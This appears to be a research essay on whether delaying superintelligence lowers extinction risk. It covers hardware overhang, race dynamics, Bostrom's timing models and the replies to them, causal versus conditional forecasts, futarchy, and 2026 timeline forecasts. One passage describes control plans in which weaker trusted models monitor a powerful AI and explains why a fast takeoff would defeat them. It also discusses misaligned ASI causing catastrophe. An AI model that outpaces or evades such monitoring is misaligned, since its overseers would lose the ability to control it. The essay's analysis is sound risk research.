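Whether a late arrival involves an overhang depends on why it is late. If ASI needs more computing power than people expected, developers will already have been using the hardware they had. If it needs a missing idea, hardware could accumulate for decades until someone has the idea. If governments stop training, the result depends on whether they also stop chip production. Plan A, the proposal for the United States and China to control new chips jointly, would prevent much of the build-up. Restricting better algorithms would be harder, since researchers can develop some of them without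 large data centres.

The amount of hardware already used for AI has probably weakened the overhang argument. In 2022, McAleese thought nobody could yet afford to train or run an ASI. He suggested that large, well-funded developers might invest so heavily in hardware that one of them would be the first able to build it. The largest companies have since moved a long way in that direction, and a latecomer would therefore find less idle hardware. Because AI now accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, a long halt in training would probably also slow their production.

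This growth in computing also weakens the claim that an early start allows a slower takeoff because, while computing power is scarce, nobody can run many copies of AGI or improve it quickly, and society has time to adjust. The data centres that train today's models could also run very large numbers of copies of the first AI able to do research, so an AGI that arrived in 2028 would already have enough hardware for a fairly fast takeoff. Scarce computing power might once have made an early arrival safer, but hurrying now would gain little of that safety and would still leave researchers with less time.

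A halt that started now and lasted for decades could still create a dangerous overhang if chips kept improving. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point no government could control it.

### More developers and worse politics

Cheaper hardware would also let more groups build ASI. McAleese thinks this would make racing worse and agreements harder to reach. Small developers might not be able to afford safety teams and would be harder for inspectors to find. In his worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build an ASI.

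Suppose each developer that builds ASI has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. A late arrival could therefore be much more dangerous, even if each system were somewhat safer, because more developers might be able to build ASI by then. But McAleese also expects that the first aligned ASI would probably protect the world against later misaligned ones. If he is right, most of the danger comes from the first developer to build ASI, and the number of developers matters mainly because competition makes them hurry.

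Competition could also make worried developers hurry more than careless ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the actors who most fear extinction and most distrust their rivals' safety work have the strongest reason to race, and they do so even though their own safety research is inadequate. In the same model, a planner acting for everyone would deploy AGI only when the expected gain to all exceeded the expected loss from ruin.

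*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which pausing is in a state's own interest once it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above a certain threshold. That threshold depends partly on the capability gap between the rival states.

Both results can be right. A government that considers its rival's AI dangerous and its own fairly safe has a reason to race. If it comes to believe that its own AI is just as dangerous, winning the race is no longer worth much. Later arrival would help cooperation if governments used the time to learn how dangerous their own systems are, but would hurt it if new developers who doubted the danger joined the race in the meantime.

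McAleese thinks war between great powers could be likely this century, and that climate change could increase conflict too. Even a war that came nowhere near killing everyone could end cooperation on AI and encourage reckless development. He concludes that countries may need to carry out cooperative plans while peace lasts. But relations between countries can also improve, and a frightening accident might bring rivals together. No one can say whether international politics will be better or worse in 2045 than in 2028. Lifland was unsure for similar reasons whether extra years would help coordination.

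A very long delay could also put more capable people in charge. McAleese mentions that genetic engineering might produce far more intelligent humans, who could be better at alignment and at seeing why it matters. They would probably speed up AI progress as well. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares favour something like this, with a small team of genetically enhanced geniuses guiding the world to superintelligence after a long ban. The ban would have to last for decades, which would require the kind of cooperation that McAleese fears could break down.

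Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less outside oversight. Some countries might cheat on an agreement, or accuse others of cheating. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. He considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, since it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But leads are narrow today, so such a pause would be short.

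These arguments count more against badly designed delays than against late arrival itself. Many of the problems wouldn't arise if superintelligence came late only because it was hard to build. But the number of possible developers would still grow for as long as hardware got cheaper. This growth is probably the best reason to think that r(t) could eventually rise, though it matters less while building the most capable AI takes enormous data centres that few organisations can afford.

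### Bostrom's case for the people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the best-known recent argument against a long delay. In it, he asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to benefit people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He doesn't claim that early arrival makes extinction less likely.

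In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

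The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while AI becomes safer. He assumes that the risk from AI shrinks by a constant proportion each year, and that meanwhile each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%.

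Bostrom's formula is almost the same as Binder's. The main difference is that the loss from waiting is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's, because he counts individual deaths, whereas Binder counts only human extinction. The table applies both formulas to a starting risk of 50%.

| Aim | Yearly danger while waiting | If AI risk shrinks by 2% a year | If AI risk shrinks by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of extinction | 0.08% | Wait about 128 years | Wait about 40 years |
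| Lowest chance of extinction | 0.5% | Wait about 46 years | Wait about 23 years |
| Longest average life for people now alive | 2.5% | Build at once | Wait 9.4 years |

In both McAleese's model and Bostrom's basic model, superintelligence is safer the later it arrives. But two people who agree about every risk could still disagree about how long to wait. Given slow safety progress and Ord's estimates of other dangers, someone who wants to avoid extinction should wait more than a century for superintelligence, while someone who wants to maximise the average lifespan of living people should accept a 50% chance of killing them all today.

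For a starting risk of 50% and this rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Valuing future years 3% less for each year they lie ahead lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years less the longer they already expect to live, it rises to 8.4 years. The wait therefore stays within about a decade under these adjustments.

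He also allows safety progress to vary over time. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk shrinks by 5% a year for the five years before AGI. Once AGI exists, it shrinks at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it fully.

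This hurried plan leaves a risk of about 26% at launch. Taking the normal five years to reach AGI and then pausing for just as long would lower it to about 20%. Other dangers, at 0.5% a year, would add only about 2.5 percentage points over the five extra years, so people whose aim is to avoid extinction should prefer the slower plan. Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and then slow down also depends on developers being able to pause. If narrow leads or political pressure prevented the pause, hurrying would leave the risk at 50%.

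Treatments for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would also change Bostrom's results. If people could expect such treatments soon, most of those alive today could survive a long wait for superintelligence. He says a delay of 50 years might then make sense.

### The replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised their importance. Häggström also doubts that living people would accept the gamble. He thinks most ordinary people would find an offer of a 1,000-year lifespan absurd if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

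Readers raised similar objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum. One pointed out that his calculation leaves out things people want, such as the world's survival. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. But a third defended the focus on living people, noting that birth rates are falling and that political debate rarely concerns the distant future.

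Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth, but considers it part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to work out the best timing for avoiding extinction, but set this aside because the paper was already long, and he says he may never return to it. That missing analysis is the one most relevant to forecasts of extinction. His models are useful mainly for showing how much illness and ageing add to the harm of waiting. People who care about both the living and future generations have to decide how much weight to give each.

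The choice is further complicated if AIs' welfare counts too. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that reducing extinction risk doesn't by itself give a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, a reason for delay. If AIs replaced humanity and had good lives, the universe could still contain a great deal of welfare. A utilitarian could favour delay if they assumed that AIs won't be conscious in a way that matters morally, or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. This argument is about how bad extinction would be and doesn't change its probability.

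### What economists add

Economists have studied a similar choice between growth and survival. According to Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone. Jones found that the planner's choice depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

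A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and that people currently value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Running the AI is worth the risk until they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, because each year they accept a 1% risk of losing everything in exchange for a 10% rise in consumption. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, they reach that point and stop running the AI after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value faster (a curvature of 2, in economists' terms, rather than the logarithm's 1), they stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

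Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, which agrees with Bostrom's result. But the risk in Jones's main model is the same every year, so starting later would not make the AI safer. A 2024 extension by Houlden adds growth from sources other than AI and lets pauses and investment improve safety. Without an extension like this, Jones's model can't show whether late arrival is more or less dangerous than early arrival.

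Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) gives a reason to hurry. He suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing such a catastrophe. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raised the risk in the short term.

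The argument is more convincing for growth in general than for a race to superintelligence, because it works only if people become rich and spend their wealth on safety before the greatest danger comes. If the growth comes from superintelligence, that danger may come first.

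## Is the extra risk caused by early arrival, or only revealed by it?

Forecasters can give a higher risk for earlier arrival without believing that delaying superintelligence would make it safer. They are estimating how likely extinction would be if they learned that superintelligence had arrived by, say, 2030. A government considering a delay needs to know how much the delay itself would change the risk. The two numbers can be very different, because whatever causes superintelligence to arrive early may also make it dangerous.

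Statisticians write P(extinction | early arrival) for the probability of extinction once we learn that superintelligence arrived early. They write P(extinction | do(early arrival)) for the probability if someone made it arrive early without changing anything that came before. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might lower the risk of death a little.

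### A delay that does nothing

Suppose the risk of extinction is 40% if the takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow, and the arrival date has no effect of its own. Suppose also that the takeoff is fast in three-quarters of early arrivals and one-quarter of late ones.

| Arrival | Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5% |
| Late | 25% | 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5% |

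A forecaster who believes all this should report that extinction is nearly twice as likely if superintelligence arrives early. But suppose a treaty delays superintelligence by twenty years in a world where it would have come early. If the treaty doesn't change how easily AI can improve itself, the takeoff is still fast in three cases out of four and the risk is still 32.5%. The treaty would not prevent extinction in any of these cases, though someone who mistook the 15-point difference for the benefit of delay would expect it to do so in about one case in seven.

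The forecast is still useful for other purposes. Anyone who learned that superintelligence was coming early should raise their estimate of the danger, and a charity preparing for an early arrival would want to know the 32.5% forecast.

A treaty could also deliver part of the difference by continuing to limit the speed of AI research after the delay ended. If this lowered the chance of a fast takeoff from 75% to 50%, the risk would fall to 25%. Half of the 15-point difference would then be a real benefit, but it would come from the speed limit rather than the later date.

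The gap due to takeoff speed alone is the difference in how often takeoffs are fast, multiplied by the difference in risk between a fast takeoff and a slow one. In the example, that is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. The same calculation limits how much of the gap in real forecasts takeoff speed could explain. In 2022, Lifland's estimates fell by 20 points from the earliest arrival to the latest, and his readers' medians fell by 53. If early arrivals were again 50 percentage points more likely to have a fast takeoff, Lifland's gap would require a fast takeoff to be 40 points riskier than a slow one, which is possible, but his readers' gap would require an impossible difference of 106 points. So the readers must have linked early arrival to fast takeoff more strongly than the example does, or had other reasons for thinking early arrival dangerous.

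### The link between arrival date and takeoff speed

The AI Futures Project quantified this link with a model that simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about AI research (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The results depend heavily on how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

In the model, b is the ratio of the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes to the time the previous doubling took. It is calculated for the period after AI has taken over all the research, and counts only improvements in research taste. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months. If b is 1.2, they take about 13 years. Takeoffs in the model are faster than these figures because computing power and coding also improve.

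With Lifland's estimates for the model's inputs, b is about 1.2 in the median case and below 0.7 in 17% of simulations. The figure of 0.7 comes from the older model behind *AI 2027*. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share with b below 0.7 rises to 35%. A superhuman coder is an AI that could replace a leading project's programmers even if each of them were as good as the best one, worked thirty times faster and had thirty copies.

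The rise from 17% to 35% has two causes. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and the authors assumed that AI's progress in coding and in research taste go together. The rise is therefore partly a result of their assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

The link is also weaker than the one in the example. If a b below 0.7 counts as a fast takeoff and the risks stay at 40% and 10%, the risk is 20.5% when the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and 15.1% across all simulations. The gap is about five points, compared with fifteen in the example. Comparing early arrivals with only the late ones would widen the gap somewhat.

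Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, isn't sure the link is real. He suspects that after a long wait a hardware overhang could make the takeoff extremely fast, especially because the first methods to succeed would probably use computing power wastefully. Late arrivals could therefore have faster takeoffs than early ones. He also trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that growth in computing power will slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. That would limit the overhang but not prevent it.

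Even if we knew the arrival date, most of the uncertainty about takeoff would remain. Lifland's median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but his 80th percentile is around ten.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect slower takeoffs after longer waits. First, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these and people will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, superintelligence takes longer to reach and the takeoff is slower.

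Both reasons concern facts about the technology that a delay wouldn't change. A treaty that held AI back until 2045 wouldn't make software harder to improve. Forethought doesn't need the distinction, because it asks how people should spend money and effort given each arrival date, rather than whether to change it.

Forethought also explains why a fast takeoff would be more dangerous. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor it, help train it and protect important computer systems from it. If capabilities rise quickly, those models fall too far behind to be much use, and people have less time to react.

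### What else an early arrival would reveal

Takeoff speed is only one of the things people would learn from an early arrival.

| What early arrival suggests | Effect on the risk | Would a deliberate delay change it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI research sped itself up | Higher | Not unless the delay also limits self-improvement |
| Present methods were enough | Perhaps lower | Possibly, if developers changed methods while they waited |
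| Regulation was weak | Higher | Yes, if governments caused the delay |
| No major war or chip shortage got in the way | Lower if peace helps cooperation, higher if plentiful chips speed up the takeoff | Only indirectly |

Superintelligence might be safer if it arrives early, through present methods. Today's language models learn from human writing before any other training, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values, and developers may find it fairly easy to make them act on those values. Forethought says it would be much harder to teach human goals to an AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. It calls this advantage of language models the most convincing reason to think early arrival is safer, though it still thinks the risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. If present methods are unusually safe, a long ban on training large models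 could raise the risk by pushing developers towards unfamiliar methods that need less computing power.

Early arrival adds risk through weak regulation only if a delay would have made regulation stronger. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government investment in safety research. A ten-year delay would give governments time to change this, as the earlier arguments about laws and treaties assumed. But some governments might be just as careless in 2037. In their case, early arrival would be a sign of carelessness, and a chance delay would not make them more careful.

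An early arrival would also mean that no war had destroyed the chip factories or the relations between the countries that depend on them. Forethought's two forecasters gave rough guesses for the chance of war, engineered disease or a similar catastrophe over the next century, assuming no AI takeover and no extreme concentration of power. Their guesses were 1.5% and 3% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and 4.5% and 5% if that takes until 2045. These differences are much smaller than the falls in Lifland's and his readers' estimates, so the absence of war probably explains little of the slope.

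### What a late arrival would reveal

Superintelligence could arrive late because it was hard to build or because people held it back. If it was hard to build, the takeoff is more likely to be slow. After decades of restraint, an overhang could make the takeoff very fast, but countries that had managed such restraint might also insist on strict safety tests. Restraint can also fail, as in Kokotajlo's story of a broken ban.

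Suppose a forecaster thinks about a superintelligence that arrives after 2050, with the following guesses.

| Reason for the late arrival | Chance that this was the reason | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence was hard to build | 70% | 15% |
| A treaty held and researchers used the time well | 20% | 5% |
| A ban collapsed and a secret project rushed ahead | 10% | 50% |

The forecaster's overall risk for late arrival is 16.5%. But a government can only attempt restraint; it can't choose whether superintelligence is hard to build. In this example, the attempt works two times out of three, and then the risk is 20%. The published 16.5% would make the attempt look safer than the forecaster thinks it is.

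The bias can also make delay look worse than it is. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a hypothetical climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. Voters demand the treaty only after emissions have risen and the weather has become frightening. Emissions would then be higher in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it, even though the treaty didn't raise them.

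Something similar could happen with AI if governments slow it down only when it alarms them. Suppose the risk of extinction without intervention is 60% in alarming worlds and 10% in calm ones, and that delay halves the risk but happens only in the alarming worlds. The risk is then 30% for late arrival and 10% for early arrival, so delay appears to triple the risk even though it halved the risk in the alarming worlds. Most forecasts give a lower risk for later arrival, so this effect is evidently not strong enough to reverse the trend, but it could be hiding part of the benefit of delay.

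### The dispute over conditional markets

Forecasters and economists have argued about the same problem in prediction markets. In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless some other event happens. Manifold's market on doom if AGI arrives by 2040 appears to work this way.

In 2022, traders using play money gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight calculated from related markets that the chance without one was about 5.4%. Traders might have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to fighting between NATO and Russia. But they could have given the same prices if they thought the no-fly zone itself was harmless, and that declaring one would show that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would soon do something worse. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by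 Anders_H, gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, yet the chance is 1 in 3 in the cases where Clinton wins and 1 in 4 in the cases where Bush does.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system in which governments or companies use conditional markets to choose policies. Dynomight argues that market prices can mislead even when they determine the choice. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

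*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes an experiment in which Manifold user Bolton Bailey had traders bet on two coins. Everyone knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders bid coin B far above it. They had reason to pay more for B, because it would either always land heads or always land tails. If it always landed tails, other traders might find out, the price would fall and the buyer would get a refund. If it always landed heads, the price would rise and the contract would pay. The rules revealed which kind of coin B was a day before the market closed, and the prices were right by the close.

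Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can solve this in general. Two traders might agree about everything that happens if the bets go ahead, but disagree about what would happen if the market cancels them. Under any payout rule, they expect to earn the same amount and will bid the same, even though they disagree about how likely the outcome is overall.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in the coin example are badly biased. He blames new information that comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. If the decision immediately follows the prices, no new information can influence it. He also suggests letting people with inside information trade, and adding "wait and decide later" as a market option if nobody knows when the decision will come.

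In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a market that wrongly advises a company to keep its chief executive because the board knows more than the traders. He built this example as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare overall. As a further safeguard, he would have a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that critics' contrived examples, such as trick coins, have let Hanson keep answering that the market should be in charge.

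Whoever is right about futarchy, Hanson's remedies don't work for the arrival of superintelligence. In the years between a forecast and the arrival, people learn how fast AI can improve itself and how dangerous it looks, and what they learn affects when superintelligence arrives. By Hanson's account, this order of events causes the bias. No single person chooses the date, and nobody would agree to choose it at random. A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias disappears for a trader whose bid would tip the decision, but no bid on a forecasting site can make superintelligence arrive earlier.

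Surveys have the same problem, even though they involve no refunds. A respondent who honestly reports the risk of extinction given early arrival will include the risk that early arrival only reveals, as well as any risk it causes.

### Questions closer to the causal effect

Fixing the takeoff speed in the question can bring forecasts closer to measuring the effect of delay. Forecasters would give the risk for early and late arrival with a fast takeoff, then for early and late arrival with a slow one. In the example at the start, they would answer 40% for both dates with a fast takeoff and 10% for both with a slow one, which correctly shows that the date makes no difference.

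Dynomight describes a similar design for deciding whether to fire a chief executive, with separate markets for a recession and no recession, but doesn't like it. The design works only if the question holds fixed everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision changes. A pause might change takeoff speed. If it built up so much unused hardware that every takeoff became fast, the risk in the example would rise from 32.5% to 40%. Forecasters who had to assume the same takeoff speed with and without the pause would miss this harm. It would be better to hold fixed the takeoff speed that would have followed without the pause, and let forecasters judge how the pause would change it.

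A question can also specify the cause of the delay. "If superintelligence arrives after 2050" covers delays caused by treaties, failed bans, wars and difficult technology. A more useful version would describe a world on course for superintelligence in 2030, then ask for the risk if nobody intervenes and if the United States and China stop all large training runs until 2040. It would have to specify what research may continue and how the halt ends, and count risk over the same number of years after arrival in both cases.

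Scott Alexander used this kind of wording for a different forecast in Astral Codex Ten. He gave a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. He said he was imagining the American position "magically changing", rather than the worlds full of warning shots in which it really might change. Imagining the change this way is close to what statisticians mean by "do".

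A real pause would probably follow an alarming event, so supporters of a pause might find it too artificial to imagine one with no cause. They could instead describe the event and ask forecasters to estimate the risk in that world with and without a pause.

An accidental delay would be another useful case. Hanson has suggested markets that count only if an election is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random. For AI, a question could be conditional on an earthquake destroying the factories that make most advanced chips and delaying superintelligence by five years. The earthquake wouldn't be evidence of how difficult or dangerous AI is. But it would leave developers with fewer chips, so the answer wouldn't apply to a treaty that let chip production continue.

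Forecasters also need to be told which kind of answer to give, because they interpret the same wording differently. In the 2022 poll, Lifland mainly judged the effect of extra time, while Kokotajlo pictured the sort of world in which AGI still hadn't arrived by 2042. Asking each forecaster for the risk given a late arrival, and separately for the risk if someone delayed an early one, would show how much of the difference in risk between early and late arrival they attribute to the delay itself.

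## How is a timeline forecast combined with a conditional risk forecast?

To get the total risk from superintelligence, a forecaster multiplies the chance that it arrives in each period by the risk if it arrives then, and adds up the results. For example, if the chance of arrival in the 2030s is 10% and the risk given arrival in that decade is 40%, the decade adds four percentage points to the total.

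If f(t) is the timeline forecast and r(t) is the risk by arrival date, the total is

P = ∫ f(t) r(t) dt

or, if the forecasts are for whole periods,

P = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

Forecasters can add the parts without counting any possible future twice, because superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once. The chances of arrival can add up to less than 100%, because under the earlier assumption, futures without superintelligence add nothing to the total. Every r has to describe the same outcome over the same length of time after arrival.

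### Lifland's sum

In 2022 Lifland gave both a timeline forecast for AGI and a conditional forecast of existential catastrophe. The table shows how they combine into his total, then repeats the calculation with a shorter timeline invented for illustration. The contributions are in percentage points.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Lifland's timeline | Contribution | Shorter timeline | Contribution |
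|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025–30 | 60% | 8% | 4.8 | 30% | 18 |
| 2030–40 | 55% | 28% | 15.4 | 40% | 22 |
| 2040–60 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 20% | 10 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45 | 100% | 54.5 |

The shorter timeline nearly doubles the chance that AGI arrives before 2040, from 37% to 70%, but the total risk rises by only about four percentage points. The risk from arrival before 2030 more than triples, from about 5.5 points to 18.

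The total rises so little because Lifland thinks a late arrival is nearly as dangerous as an early one. The shorter timeline moves 34 points of probability from later periods, with an average risk of about 46%, to earlier ones, with an average risk of about 58%. The difference is 12 points, and 34% of 12 is about 4, so the total rises by about 4 points. A change in timelines alone could raise Lifland's total to at most 60%, which is what it would be if AGI were certain to arrive before 2030.

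The timing of the risk matters more for preparation than the total. If the probability of arrival before 2030 is spread evenly over 2027 to 2029, the accumulated risk passes 10% in the second half of 2028 on the shorter timeline, compared with about 2033 on Lifland's original timeline.

If the forecast risk is lower for later arrival dates, each year that passes without AGI also lowers the total slightly. Lifland gave a 1% chance to AGI arriving before 2025. It didn't, so that 1% is removed and his other probabilities are scaled up to sum to 100%, which lowers his total to 50.3%. If two-fifths of his next period has also passed without AGI, the total falls to 50.0%.

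### A steeper curve

The total risk is more sensitive to timelines when r(t), the risk of extinction if superintelligence arrives at time t, is steeper. A copy of the Metaculus page from 14 November 2025 gives risks of 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%, which are unconfirmed but can serve as an example of r(t).

These risks give a total of 22% with Lifland's timeline and 31% with the shorter one. That is a rise of nine points instead of four, or two-fifths instead of a twelfth. Arrival before 2030 accounts for 4.5 points of the first total and 15 points of the second. Replacing the three earliest risks with the 53%, 40% and 29% in an October 2025 copy of another Metaculus page gives totals of 22% and 28%.

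The median risks from Lifland's readers, which fall from 87% to 34%, give a similar result. The total risk is about 49% with his timeline and 61% with the shorter one.

Shorter timelines therefore bring risk forward much more than they raise the total, unless r(t) is steep. In all these examples, the early part of the risk at least triples, while the total rises by a twelfth to two-fifths. Someone who greatly shortens their timelines but barely changes their estimate of total risk may be reasoning correctly, but they should still expect the danger much sooner.

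### Timeline forecasts at the end of 2026

The difficulty in late 2026 is that forecasters disagree about f(t) by decades.

The slowest of the prominent forecasts comes from the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The last three probabilities assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so each has to be multiplied by 80% before it goes into the sum. The results are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

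Metaculus members expect AGI much sooner. In a copy of the site's question list from 26 October 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for a weaker test, which Metaculus calls weakly general AI, was 3 September 2027. In a copy from 26 July, the two medians were October 2032 and August 2028, so they became earlier by almost two years and almost one year, respectively, in three months.

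A proper calculation of the date of superintelligence would combine every possible date for weak AGI with every possible gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. Adding the medians is unreliable because the medians of two very uncertain quantities don't generally add up to the median of their sum. For example, adding the median gap of 28.1 months to the September 2027 date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Different people answered the questions, so this absurd order can arise even if nobody on Metaculus believes it.

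The fastest detailed forecast is more recent than both. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI there was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because AI models were helping.

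Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The range covers differences between the forecasters.

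The AI Futures Project, where they work, had shifted its forecasts much more slowly until then. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, the project reported only slightly shorter timelines. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo then put the chance of AI that surpasses top experts by the end of 2027 at 23%, down from 25%.

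Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
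| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on information from one company. Adding an estimate that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May also moved the model's February 2027 date later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

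METR's evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying competitors could use it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR puts the pace at between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied.

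This is a good reason to doubt that test scores measure progress towards automated research. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less than the other two companies, so he can't show that METR was wrong about the pace there.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between Naam and the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Unless companies act to slow down, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, partly because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress.

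The expert panel answered about six months before METR's report, and Metaculus members about ten days before it, so neither forecast takes it into account. The experts' dates may also have been too late to begin with. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. His comparison mainly covers benchmarks and revenue, and people could be wrong about those but right about how long AGI will take. Still, it makes the panel's dates look more like the late end of a reasonable range than the middle.

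### One risk curve, two timelines

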